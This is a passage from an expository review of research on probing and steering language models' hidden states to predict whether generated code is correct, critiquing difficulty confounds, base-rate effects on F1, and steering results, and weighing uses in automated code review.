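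Some failures may also reflect the limit on answer length, which Di Cicco set at 1,024 tokens. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, allowed 4,000 tokens on LiveCodeBench and still got no usable program from 10% to nearly 50% of answers, depending on the model. Some models often used all their tokens on reasoning. Klassert excluded the answers without a usable program. If such answers count as failures, a probe can succeed partly by predicting which tasks lead to long answers.

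### What changed after the first version

The first version of Di Cicco's paper, from June 2026, reported a higher AUC of 0.931 and also analyzed attempts to repair failed programs. When a program failed, the model received its code and the error output and tried again, up to four more times. Di Cicco measured how the hidden state at the end of the prompt changed between the failed attempt and the first repair, then compared the average change for successful repairs with the average for unsuccessful ones.

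The difference between these averages was a vector of length 14.22. Removing the variation explained by the growth of the prompt, the length of the failed code and the type of failure reduced the length to 7.13. This was still well above the average of 3.77 for randomly shuffled labels, and Di Cicco interpreted the remaining difference as a signal of successful repair.

The July revision reports a null result instead. The model repaired only 20 of the 266 programs that failed, 14 of them on the first retry. Di Cicco concludes that 14 successes are too few to estimate a direction in 2,560 dimensions.

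The two versions have very different success rates. In the earlier data, the model solved 14.0% of the tasks on the first attempt, and the first repair fixed 29.1% of the failures, so it had solved about 39% after two attempts. In the revised data, it solved 40.1% on the first attempt, and the first repair fixed only 5.3% of the failures.

One explanation, inferred from these figures, is that many of the earlier failures had a superficial cause, such as a wrong input format, which the error message helped the model fix. The earlier data fit this explanation, since the programs the model repaired had crashed more often, and returned wrong answers less often, than those it could not repair. The AUC of 0.931 may therefore have come partly from predicting which tasks would cause this problem. Prompt length also predicted the earlier outcomes better, with an AUC of about 0.720.

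### How difficulty alone can produce a high AUC

Suppose that half of the tasks are easy and the model solves 90% of them, while the other half are hard and it solves 10%. A probe detects only whether a task is easy, and it gives all easy tasks one score and all hard tasks a lower one. Of the passing programs, 90% belong to easy tasks, and of the failing programs, 90% belong to hard tasks. Drawing one passing and one failing program at random has these possible results:

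| Passing program | Failing program | Probability | Probe's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | Right |
| Hard task | Easy task | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | Wrong |
| Easy task | Easy task | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | Tie |
| Hard task | Hard task | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | Tie |

Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90, slightly higher than Di Cicco's. But if the passing and failing programs are attempts at the same task, the probe gives them the same score and does no better than chance. Campos and colleagues' prompt probe behaved almost exactly like this.

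A probe on finished code could also reach 0.90 in this example without using any information about the code, because the model's hidden state reflects the task description as well as the code.

Residualizing against LiveCodeBench's three difficulty grades would help, but tasks within a grade still differ in difficulty. Comparing attempts at the same task removes all differences between tasks, including unmeasured ones, so these studies need this control. It requires more data because tasks that a model always or never solves contribute nothing, and in the example, two attempts at the same task have different outcomes only 18% of the time.

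### Difficulty for people and for the model

Hidden states contain information about difficulty. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) used linear probes to predict how difficult people find problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The best probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the human ratings.

Models may not struggle with the same tasks as people. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) examines this on competition mathematics problems, using difficulty ratings based on students' results and the models' success rates. Probes on the prompt predicted the student-based ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, and the models' success rates with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.64.

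For GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than human ratings of difficulty did. The signal therefore isn't just difficulty for people. But this doesn't show that the model estimates its own chances of success, because the hidden state reflects a problem's topic, and a probe trained on the model's results can learn which topics the model usually fails on.

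For code, Lugoloobi and colleagues used a probe to predict whether at least one of a model's five programs for a LiveCodeBench task would pass. They compared the probe with two baselines that use only the text of the prompt. One uses the prompt's length in words. The other, TF-IDF, counts the words in the prompt and gives more weight to words that are rare in other prompts.

| Model | Tasks solved | AUC, probe | AUC, TF-IDF | AUC, length |
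|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

TF-IDF came within 0.06 of the probe for the two Qwen models and slightly beat it for the DeepSeek model. Length did much worse, about as badly as in Di Cicco's data. Comparing a probe only with length can therefore make the probe look much better than it is. Di Cicco's probe beat length by 0.185 even after residualization, but its lead over TF-IDF might have been only a few hundredths. The words in a prompt can reveal its topic and the style of the contest it came from, and both may be related to difficulty.

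A model's success may also be harder to predict from the prompt when the model reasons at length before answering. When GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning setting was raised from lowest to highest, its success on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network still reached an AUC of 0.76 at the highest setting, so some of the information may still be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

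On LiveCodeBench, the linear probe's AUC was 0.71, 0.67 and 0.69 at the low, medium and high settings, and the model's success rate hardly changed between them. All three AUCs are far below those for the Qwen models. High scores from small models that answer directly may therefore be weak evidence about stronger reasoning models.

### Whether the signal changes as the model writes

Once a model starts writing, its hidden states can differ between attempts at the same task. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested how soon a probe can use these differences, though on logic puzzles rather than code. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times for each token. The probe used the average hidden state over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. Kirin excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion by then.

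On the first set of puzzles, the probe predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a baseline that used the model's token probabilities. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder puzzles and added facts about each one to the baseline, such as prompt length and the number of proof steps. This baseline scored 0.681, the hidden states 0.683 and the two together 0.734, but the confidence interval for the gain included zero. When the baseline also contained the hidden state at the end of the prompt, the first 48 tokens added 0.049 (confidence interval 0.008 to 0.089). The hidden states thus seem to gain a little information about the outcome after the model starts writing.

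Kirin also compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle. The probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. Difficulty cannot explain this result, but the visible text might, because a TF-IDF classifier given the same prompt and 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs.

Both methods may have detected how quickly an answer reached its conclusion. In a larger analysis of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually reached its conclusion sooner. The probe was right on 76% of the pairs where this happened and 52% of the rest. On school mathematics problems, it was right on 53% of pairs, which is consistent with chance. A probe may therefore distinguish two attempts at the same task by how the model goes about answering, without detecting a specific mistake.

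Klassert compared probes at four positions: the first and last tokens of the whole answer, and the first and last tokens of the program inside it. Four open models, the largest with about 32 billion parameters, wrote ten answers for each task in LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench. The best single-token probe reached an AUC of 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, and methods that followed the hidden states through the program did not consistently do better.

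The last token can already reflect all the code before it, so this does not mean that the signal stays the same throughout the program. But 0.90 is hardly higher than the 0.88 to 0.89 that Di Cicco and Campos and colleagues reached with the prompt alone, although their models and data differed.

Klassert also reports a best F1 of 0.96, but F1 can be high simply because most of the programs are correct. Of the usable LiveCodeBench programs by NVIDIA's Nemotron model, 87.5% passed, so calling all of them correct would give an F1 of 0.93.

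Coding agents edit software and run tests over many steps, so researchers can follow the signal for much longer. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 runs by agents built on two open models. The agents worked on real software projects and took a median of 52 steps. Linear probes predicted whether the current version of the code passed its tests, with an AUC of up to 0.83. Other probes predicted whether the version a given number of steps later would pass.

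| AUC for the Laguna-XS.2 model | Current version | 25 steps later | 50 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench-Verified | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| SWE-Bench-Pro | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The difficulty of a task stays the same during a run, so a probe that detected only difficulty should predict the outcome about as well 50 steps ahead as it does for the current version. The steep fall in predictive performance suggests that most of the signal depends on the current state of the program.

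The signal may not come from the code itself. The agents see test results as they work, and every run starts with code that fails the tests. A probe could score well by detecting that the agent has just seen its tests pass, or how far the work has progressed. Silva and colleagues retrained their probes on shuffled labels, and the AUC fell to 0.50. But shuffling breaks the labels' link to progress as well as their link to the code, so this test cannot show which of these the probes relied on.

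### Which studies compare attempts at the same task

Ribeiro and colleagues describe prompt probes as reading "the same signal" as probes of finished code, only earlier. That would be hard to show with prompt probes, because they cannot distinguish between attempts at the same task. The table sorts the main results by whether they involve comparing attempts at the same task.

| Study | What the probe uses | Comparison | Result |
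|---|---|---|---|
| Di Cicco | Prompt | Across tasks | AUC 0.881 |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Prompt | Across tasks | AUC 0.67 to 0.91 on LiveCodeBench |
| Silva and colleagues | Agent's work so far | Across tasks | AUC up to 0.83 |
| Vu and colleagues | Finished answer | Across tasks | Average accuracy 0.67 when trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval |
| Campos and colleagues | Prompt | Both | AUC 0.891 across tasks, 0.514 within them |
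| Kirin | Prompt and first 48 tokens (logic) | Both | AUC 0.758 across puzzles, 74% of pairs within them |
| Bui and colleagues | Finished answer | Within tasks, when choosing a program | 1 to 6 points more correct programs |
| Ribeiro and Devanbu | Finished program | Within tasks | Mixed results when ranking a model's own programs |
| Miglani and colleagues | Program | Within tasks | AUC 0.677 for Qwen2.5-Coder |

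Results within tasks are mostly weaker than results across tasks, but the gap does not show how much of the signal across tasks comes from difficulty. Comparisons within tasks use only tasks that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. The right and wrong programs for those tasks may be more alike than usual, which could also weaken the results.

The mutant experiments also compare each reference solution only with wrong programs for the same task. Task difficulty therefore cannot explain why the BigCodeBench direction worked so well on mutants, or why it failed on independent attempts. Difficulty could explain the "error alarm" features in Gemma 2, which researchers also found in hidden states from before the model had written any code.

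## Whether the model uses the signal when it writes code

A signal of correctness can improve a program only if it affects the model's choice of tokens in time. Most code models write from left to right and can't take back a token, so if the signal appears only after the faulty line, the model can at best repair the fault further down. Researchers have looked for such an effect by checking whether the model's own layers can decode the information a probe finds, and by changing the model's internal state and testing the programs it then writes.

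### What the model's own layers can decode

In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied an outside probe and the model's own layers to the same hidden states. The task was to predict the single digit that a short Python program returns, so the results concern reasoning about code rather than judging whether it is correct. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and the 24,300 programs covered arithmetic, conditionals, loops, function calls and similar basics.

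At each layer, the researchers fitted a linear probe to predict the digit from the hidden state at the last prompt token. They then copied that hidden state into the same layer of a second prompt, which contained the question but not the code, and ran the remaining layers. Without the code, the model could favour the right digit only if its later layers could decode it from the copied state.

The probe usually found the right digit at an earlier layer than the model's own layers did. Where both methods found it, the model's layers did so 10.7 layers later on average, or about 38% of the model's depth. Sometimes the model's layers never found it. When the programs nested function calls three deep instead of one, the probe still found the answer at a similar layer, but the share of programs for which both methods succeeded fell from about 79% to 40%. In one group of failures, only the probe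 could read the right answer. Copying the earlier hidden state into the last few layers produced the right answer in 22 to 38% of these cases, so the information had been present but the model had failed to use it.

A model that fails to decode a copied state may still use the information in a normal run, where later layers can also draw on the hidden states of the code's own tokens, which the second prompt lacks. The same experiment could test for correctness by copying the state that follows a faulty program into a prompt that contains only the question of whether the program was right.

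### Adding a direction and removing it

Steering adds a direction v to the hidden state h while the model generates, with a number α that sets the strength:

h′ = h + α · v

The opposite test removes a direction from the model's weights. Let d be a direction of length 1 and W any matrix whose output the model adds to its hidden states. The edited matrix is

W′ = W − d dᵀ W

Because dᵀd = 1, dᵀW′ = dᵀW − dᵀW = 0, so the matrix's output no longer has any component along d. In the earlier invented example, where the first entry of the hidden state recorded correctness and the second recorded length, d is (1, 0). Steering with α = 3 moves a correct program from (1, 4) to (4, 4), while removal moves it from (1, 4) to (0, 4).

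Steering tests whether increasing a property is enough to change the code, and removal tests whether the model needs the property. Both can mislead, because strong steering can push the hidden state to values that never occur in normal use, and removal deletes everything the model encodes along d, including properties the researchers did not mean to remove. Both tests therefore need a control direction that disturbs the model about as much as d does.

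### Features for correct and incorrect code in Gemma 2

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) ran both tests on Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. For each MBPP task, the prompt contained a description, three test cases and a comment line to introduce the solution. The model wrote one program per task at temperature 0, always choosing the most probable token, and 29.9% of its programs passed.

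The researchers took the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model had written any code, and used existing sparse autoencoders to convert it into features at each of the 26 layers. They used half of the tasks to choose features, a tenth to set thresholds and steering strengths, and the rest for the experiments. They discarded every feature that was active on more than 2% of a sample of general text.

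To find features that predict the outcome, they used the t-statistic, which compares a feature's average strength on solved tasks (+) and failed tasks (−):

t = (μ₊ − μ₋) / √(σ₊²/N₊ + σ₋²/N₋)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's non-zero activations, and N is the number of tasks. For steering they wanted features that behave more like switches, so they used the separation score,

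s = f₊ − f₋

where f is the share of tasks on which the feature is active. Reversing the subtraction gives the scores for "incorrect" features. In each of the four searches, the feature with the highest score won.

The highest t-statistics were 5.1 for the "correct" feature and 5.7 for the "incorrect" one. These are weaker evidence than they seem, because the search covered roughly 400,000 features, and the largest score would typically be about 4.7 even if none of them were related to correctness. The formula also overstates t for features that are rarely active, because σ is calculated only from tasks where the feature is active, while N counts all tasks. For a feature active on one task in ten, t is about three times too large.

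The AUC, a better guide, was about 0.6 for both prediction features. The percentages in the paper's steering and removal experiments are all consistent with a test set of 388 tasks, of which the model solved 116 and failed 272. On a test set of that size, an AUC of 0.6 is about three standard errors above chance, so the features probably carry a weak signal. They are computed from the prompt alone, so they may only reflect how difficult the task is.

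### The error alarm and the base rate

Tahimic and Cheng describe the "incorrect" feature as a reliable error alarm. It detected failing programs with an F1 of 0.821, while the "correct" feature detected passing programs with an F1 of only 0.504. They conclude that models encode incorrect code as detectable anomalies but have no corresponding representation of correctness. If so, corruption and correctness would be separate properties inside the model, but the two F1 scores behind this conclusion have very different baselines.

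The model failed 70.1% of its tasks. A rule that flags every output therefore has a precision of 0.701 and a recall of 1, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.701 × 1 / (0.701 + 1) = 0.824

This is slightly higher than the alarm's score. The alarm's own precision of 0.703 and recall of 0.985 show how many outputs it flagged:

share flagged = recall × failure rate / precision = 0.985 × 0.701 / 0.703 = 0.982

The counts in this table are reconstructed using the overall pass rate, because the paper does not give a separate one for the tasks behind the F1 scores. But the 388 tasks imply the same rate, and all the published scores match whole numbers of programs.

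| Rule | Outputs selected (of 388) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding failing programs: "incorrect" feature | 381 | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 |
| Finding failing programs: select everything | 388 | 0.701 | 1 | 0.824 |
| Finding passing programs: "correct" feature | 265 | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 |
| Finding passing programs: select everything | 388 | 0.299 | 1 | 0.460 |

The alarm flagged 98.5% of the failing programs and 97.4% of the passing ones, so a flag gave almost no information about whether a program was correct. Of the seven programs it left unflagged, four also failed. The "correct" feature selected 83% of the passing programs and 62% of the failing ones. At the thresholds the researchers used, it separated passing from failing programs better than the alarm did, despite its lower F1. Failures were more than twice as common as successes, which alone could explain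 the claimed asymmetry.

Frequent failures also explain two other results that seem to support the alarm. Its F1 rose from 0.821 to 0.986 as the temperature rose from 0 to 1.4. Tahimic and Cheng take this as a sign of robustness, but higher temperatures usually produce more failures, and flagging every program would also reach 0.986 if 97% of them failed. On the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, which solved 38.4% of the tasks, the alarm's F1 was 0.772, compared with 0.762 for flagging every program.

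The description of what the alarm detects is also doubtful. Tahimic and Cheng infer that it responds to irregularities such as null indicators from the tokens it makes most likely, which are variants of "None". Those tokens show how the feature affects the model's output, but not what activates it. At the last prompt token, the model has not yet written any code that could be irregular. No later version of the paper or published reply seems to have addressed these points.

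### What steering fixed and broke

To steer the model, Tahimic and Cheng added the "correct" direction from layer 16 with a strength of 29. This fixed 11 of the failing programs (4.04%) and broke 17 of the passing ones (14.66%), so the pass rate fell from 29.9% to 28.4%. One of the repaired programs was a function that was supposed to count the characters in a string. Before steering, it returned zero for each character, and after steering, it counted them in a loop. The researchers had chosen the strength that fixed the most programs in the calibration tasks, without considering how many passing programs it broke.

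They report that the corrections are statistically significant. Significance is nearly automatic when the comparison is with no steering, because a model at temperature 0 repeats its output exactly, so the baseline has zero corrections and any correction is significant. The removal experiment provides a more useful comparison, since its control was a layer 1 feature whose activity did not distinguish solved from failed tasks.

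| Change to the model | Failing programs fixed (of 272) | Passing programs broken (of 116) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering towards the "correct" direction | 11 (4.04%) | 17 (14.66%) |
| Removing the control feature | 15 (5.5%) | 22 (19.0%) |
| Removing the "incorrect" direction | 6 (2.2%) | – |
| Removing the "correct" direction | – | 97 (83.6%) |

Removing an irrelevant feature fixed more programs than steering towards correctness did, with about the same ratio of repairs to breakages. Almost any disturbance must be enough to change whether some of the model's programs work. Steering and removal are different interventions, so this doesn't prove that the steering direction is useless, but the 11 programs that steering fixed aren't evidence that the direction represents correctness.

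Steering with the "incorrect" feature was even less informative. The search selected a strength of 287, about ten times higher, and the model filled its programs with repeated 8s. Tahimic and Cheng acknowledge that they did not find an effective "incorrect" steering feature.

One proposal for limiting the damage from constant steering is to steer only when the alarm predicts an error. An alarm that flags 98% of outputs would make little difference, since it would have spared at most three of the 116 passing programs from steering. Even a perfect alarm would have raised the pass rate by less than three percentage points, because steering fixed only 11 programs.

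They also measured which parts of the prompt the model attended to. Steering towards "correct" raised the share of attention on the test cases by 14.6 percentage points, and steering towards "incorrect" lowered it by 12.7 points. They conclude that successful code generation depends on attending to the tests rather than the problem description. However, the pass rate fell when steering raised attention to the tests, and they compared steered runs with unsteered ones rather than successful programs with failed ones.

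### A mechanism for correctness or for writing code

Removing the "correct" direction had the largest effect in the paper, breaking 83.6% of the passing programs, compared with 19.0% for the control. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the direction is necessary for code generation. In their example, the model wrote comments or empty strings instead of programs after the removal, which suggests that it needs the direction to write code at all. Some of the comments were still relevant to the task.

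If the direction represented correctness specifically, the model should still write runnable functions after the direction is removed, but get them wrong more often. A model that writes no code at all has lost a more basic ability. Removing whatever a model needs to indent a line would also prevent it from writing almost any correct Python program, but that wouldn't show that indentation represents correctness.

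A feature that prepares the model to start writing code would account for all of the results. A base model can't solve a task without starting a proper function, so the feature would be active more often on solved tasks and have a high separation score. Strengthening it would rarely repair an algorithm, and removing it would severely impair the model's code generation. The tokens that the feature makes more likely are mostly spaces, tabs and comment markers, which also fits this explanation. The explanation is an inference from the published results, which don't include a test of it.

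*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a study of true-or-false questions, interprets the effect of an intervention only while the model keeps giving well-formed answers ("True" or "False"). A similar rule would help for code. It would count only the outputs that still define the requested function and run, and measure how many of those pass the tests. Tahimic and Cheng do not report how many of the 97 broken programs would qualify.

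The control was also a weak match for the "correct" direction, because it came from layer 1 rather than layer 16. A better control would be another layer 16 feature that is active as often on programming prompts. Removing the "correct" direction and then asking for trivial code, such as a function that returns its input, would show whether the removal affects correctness specifically or the ability to write functions at all.

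### Directions that researchers can read but not use

Miglani and colleagues, whose probes could rank a diffusion model's attempts at the same task, also used their probe direction for steering. Steering should be more likely to work in a diffusion model because the model can still revise most of the program when the intervention takes effect. They compared the probe direction with ten random directions of the same length on DiffuCoder.

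| Steering of DiffuCoder | Share of programs that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.433 |
| Random directions (average) | 0.429 |
| Towards passing programs | 0.388 |
| Towards failing programs | 0.298 |

Steering in random directions had almost no effect, so the loss of 13.5 points from steering towards failing programs shows that the model is sensitive to this direction. But steering towards passing programs did not help. In a second experiment on 30 tasks, the model solved 15 without steering, 14 when steered towards passing programs and 5 when steered towards failing ones. It also solved 15 when steering towards passing programs was applied only to the parts of the program that were still masked.

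Miglani and colleagues then tried a direction optimised to make the tokens of the reference solutions more probable. With it, the model solved 5 tasks, and only 9 of its 30 programs compiled, compared with 26 before. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the probe direction, with a cosine of 0.108.

Another of their experiments suggests that the model does not depend much on the signal the probe detects. Adding random noise to the hidden states lowered the probe's AUC but left the share of passing programs fairly stable. If the model needed that signal to write correct code, fewer programs should have passed. However, the model might still use the same information in a way that is less sensitive to noise than the probe is.

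Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, searched for a useful direction much more thoroughly, though on an arithmetic puzzle rather than code. They trained a 3-million-parameter model to combine six numbers into a target and let it undo steps. The model was small enough that they could try many layers, positions, strengths and ways of building the direction. A computer can check whether the target is still reachable after each step, so the labels were exact even partway through a solution.

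Linear probes predicted the final outcome with an AUC of about 0.94 by the end of the solution, but steering produced no consistent gain. On 256 test puzzles, steering along the mean-difference direction at the most promising attention heads fixed five answers and broke four, and steering along a directly optimised direction fixed five and broke three. Steering along the probe direction at all the heads fixed three and broke seven. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

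Both groups therefore found a readable signal that did not improve the output, even when they optimised a direction for success. Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general pass/fail signal is too coarse to repair a program. One failing program may need a different loop boundary, another a missing update and a third a new algorithm, and no single direction can supply all three edits. Breaking a program doesn't require a specific edit, which would explain why steering towards failure works so much better than steering towards success.

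Researchers who rely on probe accuracy may also choose the wrong place to intervene. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) examined the attention heads of code models for several types of security vulnerability. The researchers ranked heads by how well a probe could read the vulnerability from them, then switched off the top 256 one at a time. A head's rank had almost no correlation with its effect on the model (between −0.07 and 0.02). For each type of vulnerability, the head with the largest effect ranked between 64th and 249th.

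Steering can work on narrower coding problems. Lucchetti and Guha (2025) used it to restore correct predictions of variable types in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*. The correction usually involves choosing a single type name, and the same kind of correction suits many programs. Suppressing Claude 3 Sonnet's code-error feature also repaired a specific visible bug rather than failing programs in general.

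### A larger gain on MBPP+

*Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports a much better result. The researchers extracted a correctness direction from two instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and used it to steer the models on MBPP+.

| Model | Largest gain in pass@1, steering forwards | Largest loss, steering backwards |
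|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 15.6% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11.0% | 11.7% |

Pass@1 is the share of tasks that the model solves in a single attempt. A change in pass@1 reflects the programs that steering repairs minus those it breaks, so these gains are net, unlike Tahimic and Cheng's 4.04%. The abstract does not specify whether the 15.6% is in percentage points, which would be 59 of the 378 tasks, or a relative gain, which would be about 9 points for a model that started at 60%. It also gives no break rate. A net gain of 59 tasks could come from 60 repairs and one breakage or from 100 repairs and 41 breakages, and steering that broke 41 programs would be much harder to use in practice.

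These are the largest gains over the settings tried, so luck in choosing the settings probably contributed. As a rough calculation, if a useless setting changes the outcome on 10% of the tasks, as often for better as for worse, its net effect has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The best of 100 such settings would typically gain about 4 points, so luck alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 9 points or more. Luck can still inflate a real effect, as the study of vulnerabilities acknowledges about its own results, for which the researchers chose the settings on the evaluation data.

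Steering may only repair one common, superficial fault. A direction that makes the model use the expected function name, or stop writing after the function ends, would raise pass@1 without making any algorithm more correct. Sorting the repaired programs by how they originally failed would show whether this is the case. The losses from steering in the opposite direction are weaker evidence than the gains, because many disturbances break code. Those losses need to be compared with the losses from steering along random directions of the same length.

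The ICML paper argues that a direction's ability to separate correct from incorrect code is not enough to predict whether steering will work, and that the axis must also have "geometric coherence". The abstract does not define the term. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) studies a similar idea with several measures, including how closely a steering direction aligns with the individual contrast examples. One simple version averages the cosine between each pair's difference dᵢ and the direction v:

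alignment = (1/N) Σᵢ (dᵢ · v) / (|dᵢ| |v|)

Suppose two pairs of programs have the differences (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their mean is (1, 0), which ranks the correct program higher in both pairs. But its alignment is only 0.20, because most of each difference is in the second coordinate, where the two pairs have opposite signs. If the differences were (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), the ranking would be just as good and the alignment would be 0.98. Adding (1, 0) to each wrong program's hidden state would then nearly produce the hidden state of its correct partner.

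This would explain the failures of steering if right and wrong programs usually differ as in the first case, which they would when each program needs its own repair. It would also make the ICML result surprising, since failed attempts at MBPP+ tasks presumably go wrong in many ways. The effects of steering also vary widely between behaviours outside code. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) notes that they are often unreliable and sometimes the opposite of what researchers intended.

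If the ICML result holds up, it favours one scale over the separate features in Tahimic and Cheng's account, because moving one way along a single axis repairs programs and moving the other way breaks them. But the result concerns programs the model writes itself, so it doesn't show whether deliberately corrupted code lies on the same axis.

### A judgment that the model does act on

Models do act on an internal judgment of code when someone asks them for one. Campos and colleagues located it in Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b by swapping parts of the hidden state between two runs. In each run, the model gave its yes-or-no verdict on a program. The swap replaced part of the first run's hidden state with the same part of the second run's:

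h′ = h₁ + R Rᵀ (h₂ − h₁)

The columns of R are six perpendicular unit vectors, so the swap changes only six dimensions of h₁. The researchers adjusted R until the first run gave the second run's answer. At the best layers, the swap produced the intended answer about 95% of the time in both models.

These six dimensions control the verdict, but the verdict is often wrong. The models' balanced accuracy, which averages their accuracy on passing and failing programs, was between 57 and 74%. Campos and colleagues therefore tested whether the same dimensions could be used to predict when the verdict is right, using programming languages outside the training data. In gpt-oss, at the layers where the swap worked at least 91% of the time, the AUC was between 0.52 and 0.58, no better than for six random dimensions. In Qwen3-Coder, the controlling dimensions were still informative about whether the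 verdict was right.

In the failed steering experiments, researchers could read correctness but could not use it to improve the output. The gpt-oss result is the reverse, because researchers could control the output with a part of the hidden state that carries little information about whether the answer is true. Campos and colleagues add that an intervention may work through pathways the model does not normally use, so even successful control does not prove that the model stores its judgment of the answer in those dimensions.

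A model that uses the six dimensions to answer questions about a finished program may not use them when it writes one. An experiment could test this by making the same swap while the model writes, copying the six dimensions from a run that produces a passing program into a run that would otherwise fail on the same task. If the second program then passed more often than after a swap of six random dimensions, the model would also be using the six dimensions to write code.

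## What the signals can and cannot do for automated code review

A signal that doesn't improve what a model writes could still help the people who check its code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to its shared code. By April 2026, it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

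The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The rate at which developers reversed merged changes stayed flat, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. The company encouraged AI use and put no limit on spending, so most companies have probably changed less. Even so, a score that takes little compute could have helped its reviewers decide which changes to read closely.

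### What a reviewer needs from a score

Most of the experiments on finished code compare several programs written for the same task. A reviewer usually has only one proposed change and must decide whether to accept it, which requires a score threshold as well as a ranking. The score should also point to the faulty line, because otherwise the reviewer still has to read the whole change. It must work on code written by people and by other models, raise few false alarms, and remain reliable across projects.

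A threshold is only useful if the probe's probabilities are realistic. Klassert tested this with the Brier score B, the average squared difference between the predicted probability that a program is correct and the outcome, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The Brier skill score compares B with the score B₀ of a forecast that always gives the overall pass rate:

skill = 1 − B / B₀

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than always predicting the pass rate scores 0. On LiveCodeBench, probes at the last token of the code scored between 0.33 and 0.46 for the four models. On BigCodeBench, where programs call outside libraries and the prompts were short instructions, the best single-token probe for each model scored only 0.04 to 0.11, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.74. These probes were trained on other tasks from the same benchmark, so they would probably do worse on an unfamiliar project.

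Ribeiro and Devanbu suggest avoiding the threshold by comparing a change with the previous version of the same code and flagging it if the score drops. This could suit a clean-up that doesn't change what the program is meant to do. But when a change adds a feature, the two versions are written for different requests, and the direction's scores are only meaningful among programs written for the same request.

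### How the share of faulty changes affects precision

Suppose a probe flags 80% of faulty changes and 20% of sound ones. Among 1,000 changes of which 100 are faulty, it flags 80 faulty changes and 180 sound ones, so only 31% of its flags are right. If 600 of the 1,000 are faulty, the same probe flags 480 faulty changes and 80 sound ones, and 86% of its flags are right. In general,

precision = tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π))

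where t is the share of faulty changes that the probe flags, f is the share of sound changes it flags, and π is the share of all changes that are faulty.

In the first case, 20 of the 740 unflagged changes are faulty, or 2.7%. In the second, 120 of 440 are faulty, or 27%, so reviewers could not safely approve them unread even though the precision looks excellent.

Benchmarks are often closer to the second case because small models fail many of the tasks, while changes to an established product are probably faulty much less often. A precision or F1 score from a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to performance in code review. The Gemma "error alarm", which flagged nearly every program, is an extreme example.

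The trade-off also depends on how well the probe separates the two groups. If the scores of sound and faulty changes followed bell curves of equal width, the probe in the example would have an AUC of about 0.88, similar to the best results on LiveCodeBench. An AUC of 0.70 is closer to Klassert's results on BigCodeBench.

| AUC | Sound changes flagged | Faulty changes caught | Precision if 10% are faulty | Precision if 60% are faulty |
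|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 20% | 80% | 31% | 86% |
| 0.88 | 5% | 52% | 53% | 94% |
| 0.70 | 20% | 46% | 20% | 78% |
| 0.70 | 5% | 18% | 29% | 85% |

A stricter threshold cannot make the weaker probe reliable. If 10% of changes are faulty and the threshold is set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the probe misses more than four fifths of the faulty changes, and most of its flags are still false alarms.

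### Choosing programs, ordering changes and saving tests

The simplest use is ranking programs before review begins. A coding tool could generate several programs, score them and show the developer only the one that scores best. The developer would not need to set a threshold, but the gains from this kind of ranking have been small or inconsistent.

Ranking changes for human review doesn't need a threshold either. In the example with 100 faulty changes, reviewers who read the 26% of changes that the stronger probe flags would see 80% of the faults. With the weaker probe, they would read 23% of the changes and see 46% of the faults, about twice as many as in a random selection of the same size.

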